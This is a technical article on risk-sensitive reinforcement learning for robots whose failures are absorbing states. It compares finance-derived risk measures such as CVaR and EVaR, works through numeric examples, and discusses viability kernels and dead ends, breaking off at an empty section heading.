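# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning when failures are absorbing states

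## Background: rewards, risk measures from finance, and failures that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's control program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a summary of the possible totals that gives more weight to low totals. Most of these summaries come from finance, where banks and investors use them to measure financial losses.

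Financial losses vary in size, and a bank can usually keep operating after a bad day. But if a robot walks off a ledge, no later action can get it back up. A designer can still compute risk measures from finance for such a robot, though it is less clear whether using them leads to sensible behaviour. Explaining why requires some definitions.

### The decision process and its absorbing states

A four-legged robot walks through a factory every night and reads gauges. The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) builds from six parts. The states are the situations the robot can be in, described by its position, leg placement and remaining charge. The actions are the things it can do, such as taking the stairs or the ramp. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads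 to state $s'$; on the stairs, this might be 0.998 for reaching the next landing and 0.002 for a fall. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, say 1 for reading a gauge and 0 for anything else. The horizon $H$ is the number of decisions in the task, possibly infinite, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

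A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Following it produces a history, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and gauges read at steps 1, 4 and 6, the return is 1 + 0.729 + 0.590 = 2.319. Because transitions are random, the same policy yields different returns on different nights, and its value is the average return. If the designer knows $T$ and $R$, finding the best policy is a planning problem, but in reinforcement learning the agent starts out knowing neither.

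A round ends when the robot docks at its charger or falls. To model these endings, researchers add an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves once it enters. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, call it a sink state, where the process stays with probability 1 and receives a reward of 0 whatever the action. An episode that stops at step 5 thus becomes an endless one in which nothing more happens after that step. If the robot in the example falls at step 5, it misses the third gauge and its return is 1.729.

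The charger and the foot of the stairs can both be absorbing states with zero reward, so this construction alone doesn't determine whether the sink is good or bad. Su and colleagues note that this depends on the other rewards. The sink can serve as the goal if every step before the end has a negative reward, and it is a place to avoid if every step has a positive reward. A failure state is an absorbing state that the designer wants the agent never to enter.

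### Measuring a random loss

Risk measures usually apply to losses, so let $Z$ be the loss from one night's round, which can be either the negative return or a cost in money. Suppose the round goes well on 80% of nights, and $Z$ is 0. On 15% of nights a worker has to recheck a few gauges, which costs 10 euros. On the remaining 5% someone has to walk the whole round by hand, which costs 100 euros. A risk measure turns this distribution into a single number. The tail measures below focus on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, called the tail level, with $\alpha = 0.10$.

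| Measure | Definition | Value for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $E[Z]$ | 6.5 |
| Variance | $E[(Z-E[Z])^2]$ | 472.75 |
| Value at risk (VaR) | $\min\{z : P(Z>z)\le\alpha\}$ | 10 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | $\min_w \{w+\frac{1}{\alpha}E[\max(Z-w,0)]\}$ | 55 |
| Entropic risk | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log E[e^{\beta Z}]$ | 9.7 at $\beta=0.01$; 70.1 at $\beta=0.1$ |
| Entropic value at risk (EVaR) | $\inf_{\beta>0}\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(E[e^{\beta Z}]/\alpha\right)$ | 88.8 |

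Variance is the oldest of these measures of financial risk. Irving Fisher suggested it in 1906, according to *Risk Measures in Quantitative Finance* (Mitra, 2009), and Harry Markowitz made it the centre of portfolio theory in 1952. It gives outcomes above the mean the same weight as outcomes equally far below it.

Value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. The robot's loss exceeds 0 on 20% of nights and exceeds 10 on only 5%, so its value at risk is 10. JP Morgan created the measure in 1994, apparently to express the whole institution's risk as one figure, and in 1995 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, based a capital requirement on it (Mitra). The weakness of value at risk is that it doesn't reflect how large the losses above that amount are. It would still be 10 if the robot's worst night cost 1,000 euros instead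 of 100.

CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The robot's worst 10% of nights are the 5% with a loss of 100 and another 5% with a loss of 10, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 55. If the loss on the worst 5% of nights were 1,000 instead of 100, CVaR would be 505. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses the formula in the table, which reaches its minimum here at $w = 10$ and gives the same figure, 10 + (0.05 × 90)/0.10 = 55. At $\alpha = 1$ CVaR equals the mean loss, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the largest possible loss.

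Entropic risk averages the exponential of the loss, then takes a logarithm to get back to euros. The exponential magnifies large losses, more so for a larger $\beta$, so the result rises from the mean (for $\beta$ near 0) towards the worst case as $\beta$ grows. Entropic risk has no tail level, so a designer who sets $\beta = 0.01$ cannot easily tell what fraction of bad nights that corresponds to.

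EVaR, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, avoids this problem by starting from a tail level $\alpha$. For any $\beta > 0$, a standard inequality bounds the chance of a large loss: $P(Z \ge z) \le e^{-\beta z}E[e^{\beta Z}]$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $z$ gives $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(E[e^{\beta Z}]/\alpha)$, an amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. EVaR is the smallest such amount over all $\beta > 0$. For the robot, the minimizing $\beta$ is about 0.05. At the same $\alpha$, EVaR is never below CVaR, and CVaR is never below value at risk.

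### Coherence, and why finance wanted it

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a risk measure should have and call a measure coherent if it has all four. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, explain these properties through an imaginary agency that certifies robots and requires a deposit $\rho(Z)$ to cover a robot's uncertain cost $Z$.

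- Monotonicity: a robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost $c$ adds exactly $c$ to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit, so it makes no difference whether the agency counts in euros or in cents.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$.

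Subadditivity is the property that mattered most to banks, because without it a rule on capital can penalise diversification. Value at risk lacks it. Take two robots whose rounds are independent, each with the losses above, and set $\alpha$ to 0.05. Each robot alone has a value at risk of 10. The chance that at least one of them has a 100-euro night is 9.75%, which is more than 5%, so for the pair the value at risk is 100. CVaR at the same level is 100 for each robot and 108 for the two together, far below the permitted 200. (Su and colleagues mark value at risk as coherent in a summary table; the example shows that it is not.)

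Minimising the mean plus the variance can favour a controller that never does better than the alternative. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal chances, to one whose cost in the same four circumstances is 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first controller never costs more, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.4375 for the second. A robot that minimises this sum therefore picks the second, because its costs are less spread out. Entropic risk is not homogeneous. At $\beta = 0.01$, doubling all of the inspection robot's losses more than triples its entropic risk, from 9.7 to 30.2. CVaR and EVaR are coherent. In 2014 the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

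Coherent risk measures can also be interpreted as protection against wrong probabilities, which matters for robots because their designers rarely know the true ones. Every coherent measure equals the worst average loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains all distributions in which no outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as in the original. With $\alpha = 0.10$, the worst of these distributions raises the probability of the 100-euro night from 5% to 50% and puts the other 50% on the 10-euro night. The average loss is then 55 euros, which is again the CVaR. Chow and colleagues extend this to whole episodes, showing that minimising the CVaR of the total loss also guards against errors in the transition probabilities, as long as the combined error over the trajectory stays within a fixed limit.

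In an episode with many steps, a risk measure can be applied once to the total loss, which is called static, or at every step to the loss still to come, which is called nested. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, point out that risk over several periods raises new issues, including the information that arrives along the way. For two independent rounds and $\alpha = 0.10$, the nested CVaR is 55 + 55 = 110 and the static CVaR is 102. The nested figure is higher because it adds the average loss in the worst tenth of each round, while the static figure averages the worst tenth of two-round totals. Majumdar and Pavone favour nesting because, under a static measure, a plan can look unacceptable today even though it will look acceptable tomorrow whatever happens. They concede that the nested number is harder to interpret. Entropic risk has the same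 value either way, which accounts for much of its appeal in sequential problems.

Papers use different signs and symbols. All the figures above treat losses as positive numbers and a smaller $\alpha$ as more averse to risk, as Chow and colleagues do. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, define CVaR on returns, so higher is better, and write $\tau$ for the tail level. Su and colleagues also work with rewards, which puts minus signs into both entropic formulas and turns the infimum into a supremum. Mitra states value at risk with a confidence level, typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, where a higher level is more cautious. Chow and colleagues correctly describe value at risk as the $1-\alpha$ quantile but mistakenly print the formula for the $\alpha$ quantile.

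### What the measures take for granted, and where finance already knew better

These formulas don't restrict what $Z$ measures, but the reasons for using them depend on assumptions about it. A deposit makes sense as a measure of risk if money can cover the loss and leave the bank poorer but still trading. The advantage of CVaR over value at risk is that it responds to the size of the losses in the tail, which is only useful if those losses differ in size. Majumdar and Pavone explicitly take it as an axiom that costs are in money, and they say that a limit on the probability of an event is suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, but not for a range of costs.

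Finance has also studied losses that cannot be undone. Actuaries have studied the bankruptcy of insurers for over a century. In a model that the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903, and that Harald Cramér later developed, an insurer starts with a surplus $u$, collects premiums at a constant rate and pays claims of random size at random times. Ruin occurs when the surplus first falls below zero, and actuaries use the model to study the probability that this ever happens. If premiums only equal expected claims, ruin is certain in the long run. If premiums exceed expected claims by 10% and claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, the insurer has a 91% chance of eventual ruin when it starts with no surplus, and about 15% when it starts with a surplus of twenty average claims.

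The actuaries Hans Gerber and Elias Shiu studied the expected value of a penalty due at the time of ruin, discounted to the present. If the penalty is 1 and there is no discounting, this value is the probability of ruin. A reinforcement learning designer does something very similar by subtracting a fixed number from the reward when a robot falls.

Portfolio theory had its own version from the start. In 1952, the year of Markowitz's paper, A. D. Roy proposed the safety-first rule: choose the portfolio with the smallest probability of a return below some disaster level $d$. *Comment* (2009), a short reply to a paper on safety-first investing, describes the aim of this approach as "economic survival". *Risks and rewards minimizing shortfall probability* recounts that Roy used Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the return. For $\mu$ above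 $d$, the chance of disaster is at most $\sigma^2/(\mu-d)^2$, and the investor makes this bound as small as possible. If the disaster level is a loss of 10%, a portfolio with a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10% has a bound of 31%, while one with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 4% has a bound of 7%. Roy's investor therefore chooses the second. Markowitz later wrote that Roy "can claim an equal share" of the honour of founding portfolio theory.

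The idea of minimising the probability of disaster, which roboticists also use, is as old as modern portfolio theory. Roy's setting was simpler than a robot's, though, because he and Markowitz both worked with a single period (Sullivan, 2011, *A.D. Roy*). Roy's rule therefore doesn't address disasters that can happen at any step, or what an investor should do differently halfway through.

A robot's fall differs from a trading loss in three ways. First, it ends the stream of rewards, as ruin does for an insurer, so the robot loses the reward for every gauge it would have read afterwards, and a fall early in the round loses more than a late one. Second, the fall may be unavoidable before it affects the rewards. Lundberg's insurer has a chance of surviving for ever as long as it has some surplus and its premiums exceed its expected claims, but a robot whose weight has passed the edge of the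 stair is certain to fall, even though it has not yet hit the floor and its rewards so far look normal. Third, the fall damages the machine. A cracked leg or a stripped gearbox costs money and takes weeks to repair, and the return includes neither the expense nor the delay unless the designer adds them.

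## What the borrowed risk measures do when every failure costs the same

Suppose the designer of the inspection robot assigns the same loss $L$ to every fall and ignores all other losses for now. The loss in a round is then $L$ with probability $p$, the failure probability, and 0 otherwise. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) studies a family of problems that includes this one, in which the loss depends only on the state where the process ends. With two outcomes, each risk measure from the previous section reduces to a short formula in $p$.

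### Each measure as a function of the failure probability

CVaR is the minimum over $w$ of $w+\frac{1}{\alpha}E[\max(Z-w,0)]$. For $w$ between 0 and $L$, only a fall exceeds $w$, so the expression becomes

$$w+\frac{p(L-w)}{\alpha}=\frac{pL}{\alpha}+w\left(1-\frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

This is a straight line in $w$, and values of $w$ outside the interval only make the expression larger. If $p<\alpha$, the line rises and the minimum is $pL/\alpha$, at $w=0$. If $p>\alpha$, it falls and the minimum is $L$, at $w=L$. Hence

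$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=L\min(1,\,p/\alpha).$$

With $L=300$ and $\alpha=5\%$, a robot that falls on 1% of its rounds has a CVaR of 60. A robot that falls on 5% of its rounds has a CVaR of 300, and so does one that falls on half of them.

The same result follows from averaging the worst fraction $\alpha$ of rounds, if one handles ties correctly. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) counts only as many of the tied outcomes as it takes to fill the fraction. If the robot falls on 2% of rounds, the worst 5% consists of those falls and another 3% of rounds in which nothing went wrong. Many papers use a simpler formula, the mean of all losses at or above the value at risk, which is correct for continuous losses but not for the two-valued loss here. When $p\le\alpha$, the value at risk is 0 and every round has a loss of at least 0, so the simpler formula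 averages all rounds and returns $pL$, the ordinary mean.

EVaR is never below CVaR and never above the largest possible loss, so it must also equal $L$ once $p$ reaches $\alpha$. For smaller $p$ it equals $qL$, where $q$ is the largest probability that satisfies

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=5\%$, doubling the failure probability from 2% to 4% doubles CVaR from $0.40L$ to $0.80L$ but raises EVaR only from $0.87L$ to $0.97L$. EVaR is thus already close to its maximum of $L$, while CVaR is further below it.

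Entropic risk is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1-p+pe^{\beta L})$, which rises with $p$ all the way to $p=1$. When $\beta L$ is large, it's approximately $L-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{p}$. Halving the failure probability then lowers entropic risk by only $0.69/\beta$, however large $L$ is.

Variance is $p(1-p)L^2$, so it is $0.09L^2$ both for a robot that falls on 10% of its rounds and for one that falls on 90%, and zero for a robot that always falls. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) rejected both variance and the worst case as measures of danger, partly because a policy with low variance can still have a high failure probability.

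### Why only the failure probability matters

All of these measures except variance rank the robots by $p$, apart from ties. The same is true of any risk measure that has the monotonicity property from the previous section and depends only on the probability distribution of the loss. Since $L$ is fixed, that distribution depends only on $p$, so the measure must be some function $f(p)$.

To see that $f$ cannot decrease, take $p<p'$ and draw a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Let one robot fall if the number is below $p$ and the other if it's below $p'$. The second robot falls whenever the first does, so its loss is never smaller, and monotonicity gives $f(p)\le f(p')$. But $f$ can be constant over a range of $p$. Value at risk is 0 for $p\le\alpha$ and $L$ for $p>\alpha$, so it only shows whether the failure probability exceeds $\alpha$. The argument doesn't apply to variance, which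 isn't monotone.

Nested CVaR can also rank a policy with more failures as less risky, because it doesn't depend on the distribution of the total loss alone, as Su and colleagues note. Suppose one corridor has fifty slippery patches, each with a 0.1% chance of a fall, and another has a single ledge with a 4% chance. The robot falls in 4.9% of its trips through the patches, so the ledge is safer. At $\alpha=5\%$, nested CVaR multiplies the chance of a fall on each patch by 20, to 2%, which over fifty patches gives $(1-0.98^{50})L=0.64L$. For the ledge it gives $0.80L$. Nested CVaR therefore assigns the lower risk to the corridor with more falls, purely because the chance of falling there is spread over many steps.

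### Two routes

A designer who only wanted fewer falls could minimise $p$, and using any monotone measure of the total loss instead would at worst add ties. Problems arise when the robot can also save something by accepting more risk. Suppose the time taken on the stairs adds 10 to the loss, with a 4% chance of a fall, while the time taken on the ramp adds 14, with a 2% chance, and $L=300$. The robot spends this time whether or not it falls, so for every measure below we add the time term to the formulas above.

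| Criterion | Stairs (4% falls) | Ramp (2% falls) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 22 | 20 | ramp |
| CVaR at 5% | 250 | 134 | ramp |
| EVaR at 5% | 301.3 | 273.8 | ramp |
| Entropic risk, $\beta=0.01$ | 66.7 | 46.3 | ramp |
| CVaR or EVaR at 1% | 310 | 314 | stairs |
| Entropic risk, $\beta=1$ | 306.8 | 310.1 | stairs |
| Worst case | 310 | 314 | stairs |

The more risk-averse settings choose the route with twice as many falls. CVaR switches to that route at a tail level of about 2.03%. Entropic risk switches at $\beta\approx0.17$, where halving the failure probability exactly offsets the 4 units of time that the ramp adds.

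Raising the penalty for a fall doesn't get the robot off the stairs. At a tail level of 1% the comparison is $10+L$ against $14+L$, so the stairs score better by 4 even if $L$ is three million. Under entropic risk at $\beta=1$, their advantage stays at about 3.3 for any larger $L$.

### Tail levels above and below the failure probability

When $\alpha$ is larger than both failure probabilities, the CVaR of a route with time cost $c$ and failure probability $p$ is $c+p\,(L/\alpha)$. This is the expected loss with a penalty of $L/\alpha$ instead of $L$. Minimising CVaR at 5% with a penalty of 300 is therefore the same as minimising the expected loss with a penalty of 6,000, and a designer who tunes both $L$ and $\alpha$ is tuning only their ratio.

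When $\alpha$ is smaller than both failure probabilities, CVaR is $c+L$, which doesn't depend on how likely failure is. This follows from the interpretation of CVaR as protection against wrong probabilities. At $\alpha=1\%$, the worst distribution can make any outcome up to 100 times as likely. A fall becomes certain at a factor of 25 on the stairs and 50 on the ramp, so the worst case on either route is a certain fall, and the quicker route has the lower CVaR.

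This seems to conflict with experiments in which a smaller $\alpha$ does make agents more careful. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, used a grid world where an agent walks past lava to a goal. A random move replaces the chosen one 10% of the time, each step costs 0.035, falling into the lava costs 1, and the goal pays 1. As $\alpha$ went from 1 to 0.04 to 0.01, the paths that they computed as optimal moved further from the lava. (They computed these paths with a method from Chow and colleagues. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) has since found flaws in using one policy for all tail levels, so the paths may not be exactly optimal.)

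The likely explanation is that the grid has room for detours with even lower failure probabilities. We can see the effect if we add a freight lift to the two routes, with a time cost of 20 and a 0.1% chance of a fall. Expected loss still favours the ramp, at 20 against 20.3 for the lift. The lift's CVaR is 26 at the 5% level and 50 at the 1% level, by far the lowest of the three routes in both cases. But at 0.1% it rises to 320, and the robot goes back to the stairs. Lowering $\alpha$ therefore makes the robot more careful only until $\alpha$ gets close to the lowest failure probability available, where it abruptly stops being careful.

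Chow and colleagues' own experiment was well on the safe side of this point. Their simulated vehicle crossed a grid of 3,312 states with 80 obstacles, where each move cost 1 and a collision cost 40 and ended the mission. They planned paths on one map and tested them on maps with slightly shifted obstacles. The risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 of 400 runs, while the policy for $\alpha=0.11$ failed in 5 and took a slightly longer route. A failure rate of 5 in 400 is far below 11%, so CVaR mostly acted as a larger collision penalty. Minimizing expected cost with a penalty of about 360 would probably have produced similar paths, although Chow and colleagues kept the penalty low because their computation grows with it.

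To be safe, a designer needs to set $\alpha$ above the failure probability of the policy that the robot ought to choose, and so needs a rough estimate of that probability beforehand. The policies that an agent tries early in training usually fail much more often, which causes a separate difficulty that *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls "blindness to success".

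### Extrapolating a tail that isn't there

Financial researchers who want a very small $\alpha$ have a different problem, a shortage of data. The worst 0.2% of 2,000 simulated episodes is only four episodes. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) gets around this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large observations. For many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail with no upper limit, and a negative $\xi$ means that losses have a maximum.

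At each training step, the algorithm simulates episodes under the current policy, picks a threshold by a series of statistical tests, and fits $\xi$ and $\sigma$ to the excesses above it. It then estimates CVaR as

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right),\qquad s=\frac{P(Z>u)}{\alpha},$$

and adjusts the policy to lower this estimate. Suppose 10% of losses exceed $u=100$, with $\xi=0.4$ and $\sigma=50$. The average of the losses above 100 is only 183, but at $\alpha=0.2\%$ the formula gives a CVaR of about 971. The 200 moderately large losses have supplied the information that four extreme ones could not.

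This works well for financial losses. At $\alpha=0.1\%$, Davar and colleagues trained a policy whose one parameter was the share of a certain risk to hedge when selling a stock option. Their method came closer to the best hedge than averaging the worst simulated losses did, and the advantage was larger with 1,000 simulated price paths than with 10,000. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. In ordinary markets the resulting policy did about as well as one trained on plain CVaR, but in the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes it cut the average hedging error from 17.49 to 10.03.

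When every fall has the same loss $L$, every excess over a threshold $u$ between 0 and $L$ is exactly $L-u$. The method estimates the shape as $\hat\xi=(S^2-\bar Y^2)/(2S^2)$, where $\bar Y$ is the mean of the excesses and $S^2$ is their variance. Because the excesses are identical, $S^2=0$ and the formula divides by zero. Pérez Mendoza and Godin rule this case out by assuming that the moments are "non-degenerate" and that each loss varies smoothly with the policy's parameters, which a loss that jumps from 0 to $L$ doesn't do. If the excesses differ by a tiny amount, the formula gives a distribution whose upper limit is almost exactly $L-u$, which the designer already knew from choosing $L$.

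Both algorithms have a fallback for samples that no Pareto tail fits. Davar and colleagues average all losses at or above the estimated value at risk, which is the simpler formula that gives the wrong answer when losses take only two values. If the robot falls in less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the simulated rounds, this fallback returns the plain average, so the robot is risk-neutral even though the algorithm is meant to make it avoid catastrophes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's fallback handles ties correctly, so it returns $L\min(1,p/\alpha)$ with the observed failure rate in place of $p$.

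Extreme value theory would be a poor fit even without the division by zero, because it estimates how large unseen losses might be. The robot's designer already knows the size of the loss and needs to estimate how often it occurs. A round in which the robot nearly fell has the same loss as one in which it stayed in the middle of the stairs, so the losses from successful rounds don't show how close the robot came to falling. The designer could instead fit the theory to a continuous quantity, such as the smallest distance between the robot's foot and the edge in each round, and estimate $p$ from that.

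Some researchers apply these methods to robots whose losses vary in size. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, trained a simulated running robot that had a 5% chance of a penalty of 50 at each step on which it exceeded a speed limit. Their agent was over the limit on 2.9% of steps, compared with 17% to 41% for three other risk-averse methods. Each penalty is the same size, but the robot keeps running afterward and can incur several more, so the total loss has a real tail. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise fit a Pareto tail to costs that accumulate over an episode, and limit an extreme quantile of the total. Such methods could also be fitted to physical damage that ranges from a scratched shell to a broken leg.

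### Losses that vary with the time of failure

In real tasks, the return also depends on when the robot falls, so there are more than two possible losses and the exact ties disappear.

It doesn't remove the problem, though. If time adds to the robot's cost only until it falls, and falls are equally likely at every point along each route, a fall on the stairs costs between 300 and 310, and a fall on the ramp between 300 and 314. At $\alpha=1\%$, the tail for the stairs is the costliest quarter of the falls, with an average of 308.75. For the ramp it's the costliest half, with an average of 310.5. The stairs still have the lower tail average, by 1.75 instead of 4.

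More generally, if the other costs of a round lie between 0 and $v$, every policy with a failure probability of at least $\alpha$ has a CVaR between $L$ and $L+v$. Among these policies, the failure probability can change CVaR by at most $v$, which is small compared to $L$ if the designer wants falls to dominate the objective. The Pareto fit now works too, and for falls spread evenly over the route it gives a shape of $-1$, which is a uniform distribution, and an upper limit of $L+v$. This fit describes when the robot falls but not how often.

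Discounting widens the range of losses but can make the ranking worse. In Chow and colleagues' grid world the discount factor is 0.95, so a collision after $t$ steps costs $20(1-0.95^t)$ for the moves plus $40\times0.95^t$ for the crash, or $20(1+0.95^t)$ in total. A crash at the start costs 40, one after 5 steps costs 35.5 and one after 40 steps costs 22.6. A successful run costs about 18.

One policy crashes after 5 steps in 2% of runs, and another crashes after 40 steps in half of them. The expected cost is about 18.5 for the first and 20.4 for the second, so minimizing expected cost selects the policy with fewer crashes. Minimizing CVaR at 5% selects the second policy, with a CVaR of about 22.6 against 25.1, even though it crashes 25 times as often, because its crashes happen later. This happens even though the loss is graded and the two policies don't tie.

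## Finding the states from which failure cannot be avoided

The last section gave failure probabilities for whole rounds. Within a round, the probability of failure depends on the current state, and it can reach 1 before anything has visibly gone wrong.

A delivery vehicle is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. It needs $v^2/(2a)=10$ metres to stop. If it starts braking 8 metres from the wall, it hits the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. The designer's list of failure states contains only collisions, so it doesn't include being 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, even though the crash is already certain.

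A rule that forbids only the actions leading directly to a collision takes effect too late to prevent one. If the vehicle makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, it covers about a metre per decision, so the rule first has an effect about a metre from the wall, where the vehicle can no longer stop. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a constraint like this can eventually become impossible to satisfy.

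### The viability kernel

The set that the designer needs is the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure for ever. If $\mathcal{X}_F$ is the set of failure states and $\phi_x^u(t)$ is the state at time $t$ after starting in $x$ under controller $u$, the kernel is

$$\mathcal{X}_V=\{x:\ \text{some } u \text{ gives } \phi_x^u(t)\notin\mathcal{X}_F \text{ for all } t\}.$$

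Every state outside the viability kernel is either a failure state or unrecoverable. For the vehicle, the kernel contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least $v^2/(2a)$, so doubling the speed to 20 m/s raises the required distance to 40 metres. From any state in the kernel, at least one action keeps the vehicle inside it. A vehicle that leaves the kernel crashes within finite time. Massiani and colleagues use this structure to prove that a large enough finite failure penalty makes optimal controllers safe.

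A small grid shows how to compute the kernel. Let the vehicle have a speed of 0 to 4 cells per step and between 0 and 6 free cells in front of it. At each step it lowers its speed by 1, keeps it, or raises it by 1 (up to 4), and then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if the new speed is larger than the number of free cells. The calculation starts with all 35 states marked as safe and works backwards from the crashes:

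1. The first pass removes the six states in which even braking leads to a crash on the next step, such as speed 2 with no free cells.
2. The second pass removes states in which every action leads to a crash or to a state that the first pass removed. At speed 3 with 2 free cells, braking uses up both cells and leaves the vehicle at speed 2 with none.
3. The third pass removes speed 4 with 5 free cells, because braking leads to speed 3 with 2 free cells.
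4. The fourth pass removes nothing, so the calculation stops.

The numbers in the table give the pass that removed each state, and "safe" marks the 25 states in the kernel.

| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
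| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | safe |

The pass number is also the largest number of steps the vehicle has left, counting the one in which it crashes. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) write the procedure as $\mathcal{K}_{k+1}=\mathcal{K}_k\cap\mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal{K}_k)$. Here $\mathcal{K}_k$ is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for the next $k$ steps, and $\mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal{K}_k)$ is the set of states with an action certain to lead into $\mathcal{K}_k$.

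For continuous states, engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It assigns each state a number, such as the smallest future distance to failure under the best controller, and the kernel is the region where that number is positive. The usual calculation also needs a grid, which quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. Wang and Zhang's reference solution for a simple car, described by two coordinates and a heading, uses 91 × 91 × 40 = 331,240 grid points. A robot with twelve state variables and 40 points for each would need about $1.7\times10^{19}$ grid points.

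### Dead ends where the agent keeps running

In 2009 NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in soft sand on Mars. It kept taking measurements and sending data until March 2010 but never drove to another site. A state like this is a dead end, and an agent that avoids every failure state can still enter one. The table compares dead ends with the other cases for a rover that has to reach a distant site.

| State of the rover | Still runs | Can avoid failure | Can reach the site |
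|---|---|---|---|
| Smashed at the foot of a cliff (failure state) | no | no | no |
| Sliding over the edge (unrecoverable state) | yes | no | no |
| Stuck in sand (dead end) | yes | yes | no |
| On firm ground | yes | yes | yes |

If reaching the goal ends the task safely, every unrecoverable state is also a dead end, but not every dead end is unrecoverable, as the stuck rover shows. The medical papers below use "dead-end" to mean an unrecoverable state, one in which death is certain.

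Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, find dead ends by ignoring all costs and maximising the probability of reaching the goal. The highest achievable probability $P^*(s)$ is 1 at the goal and elsewhere satisfies

$$P^*(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s').$$

A state is a dead end if $P^*(s)=0$.

Dead ends prevent value iteration from converging when it is used to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal. Value iteration sets all costs to 0, then updates them in repeated sweeps, calculating each state's cost from the costs of the states that can follow it. Suppose the rover stands at the edge of a sandy patch. Crossing costs 1 and has a 10% chance of leaving it stuck, driving around costs 5 and always works, and each step stuck in the sand costs 1. After $n$ sweeps, the stuck state has an estimated cost of $n$, which keeps rising because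 the true cost is infinite. The estimated cost of crossing is $1+0.1(n-1)$, which is lower than the detour's for the first 40 sweeps. If there were no detour, every route would have infinite expected cost, so the rover could not use expected cost to choose between them.

The equation for $P^*$ can have false solutions. For example, if the stuck rover can rock back and forth between two positions and the calculation starts with a probability of 1 for both, each update copies the 1 from the other position, and neither value ever falls. Kolobov and colleagues detect such traps by drawing the graph of moves that the current best actions allow and looking for loops that never reach the goal. Starting from 0 would also avoid the false solution, but their faster search methods need optimistic starting values.

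A trained agent may never reach the goal from some state only because its policy is bad. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, distinguishes dead ends for one policy from dead ends for all policies. He also defines "attention states", from which at least one policy never reaches the goal, and finds them by minimising the probability of reaching the goal. If a robot can wait indefinitely, every non-goal state is an attention state, so the label is informative only when the robot has to keep moving.

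### When every action carries some risk

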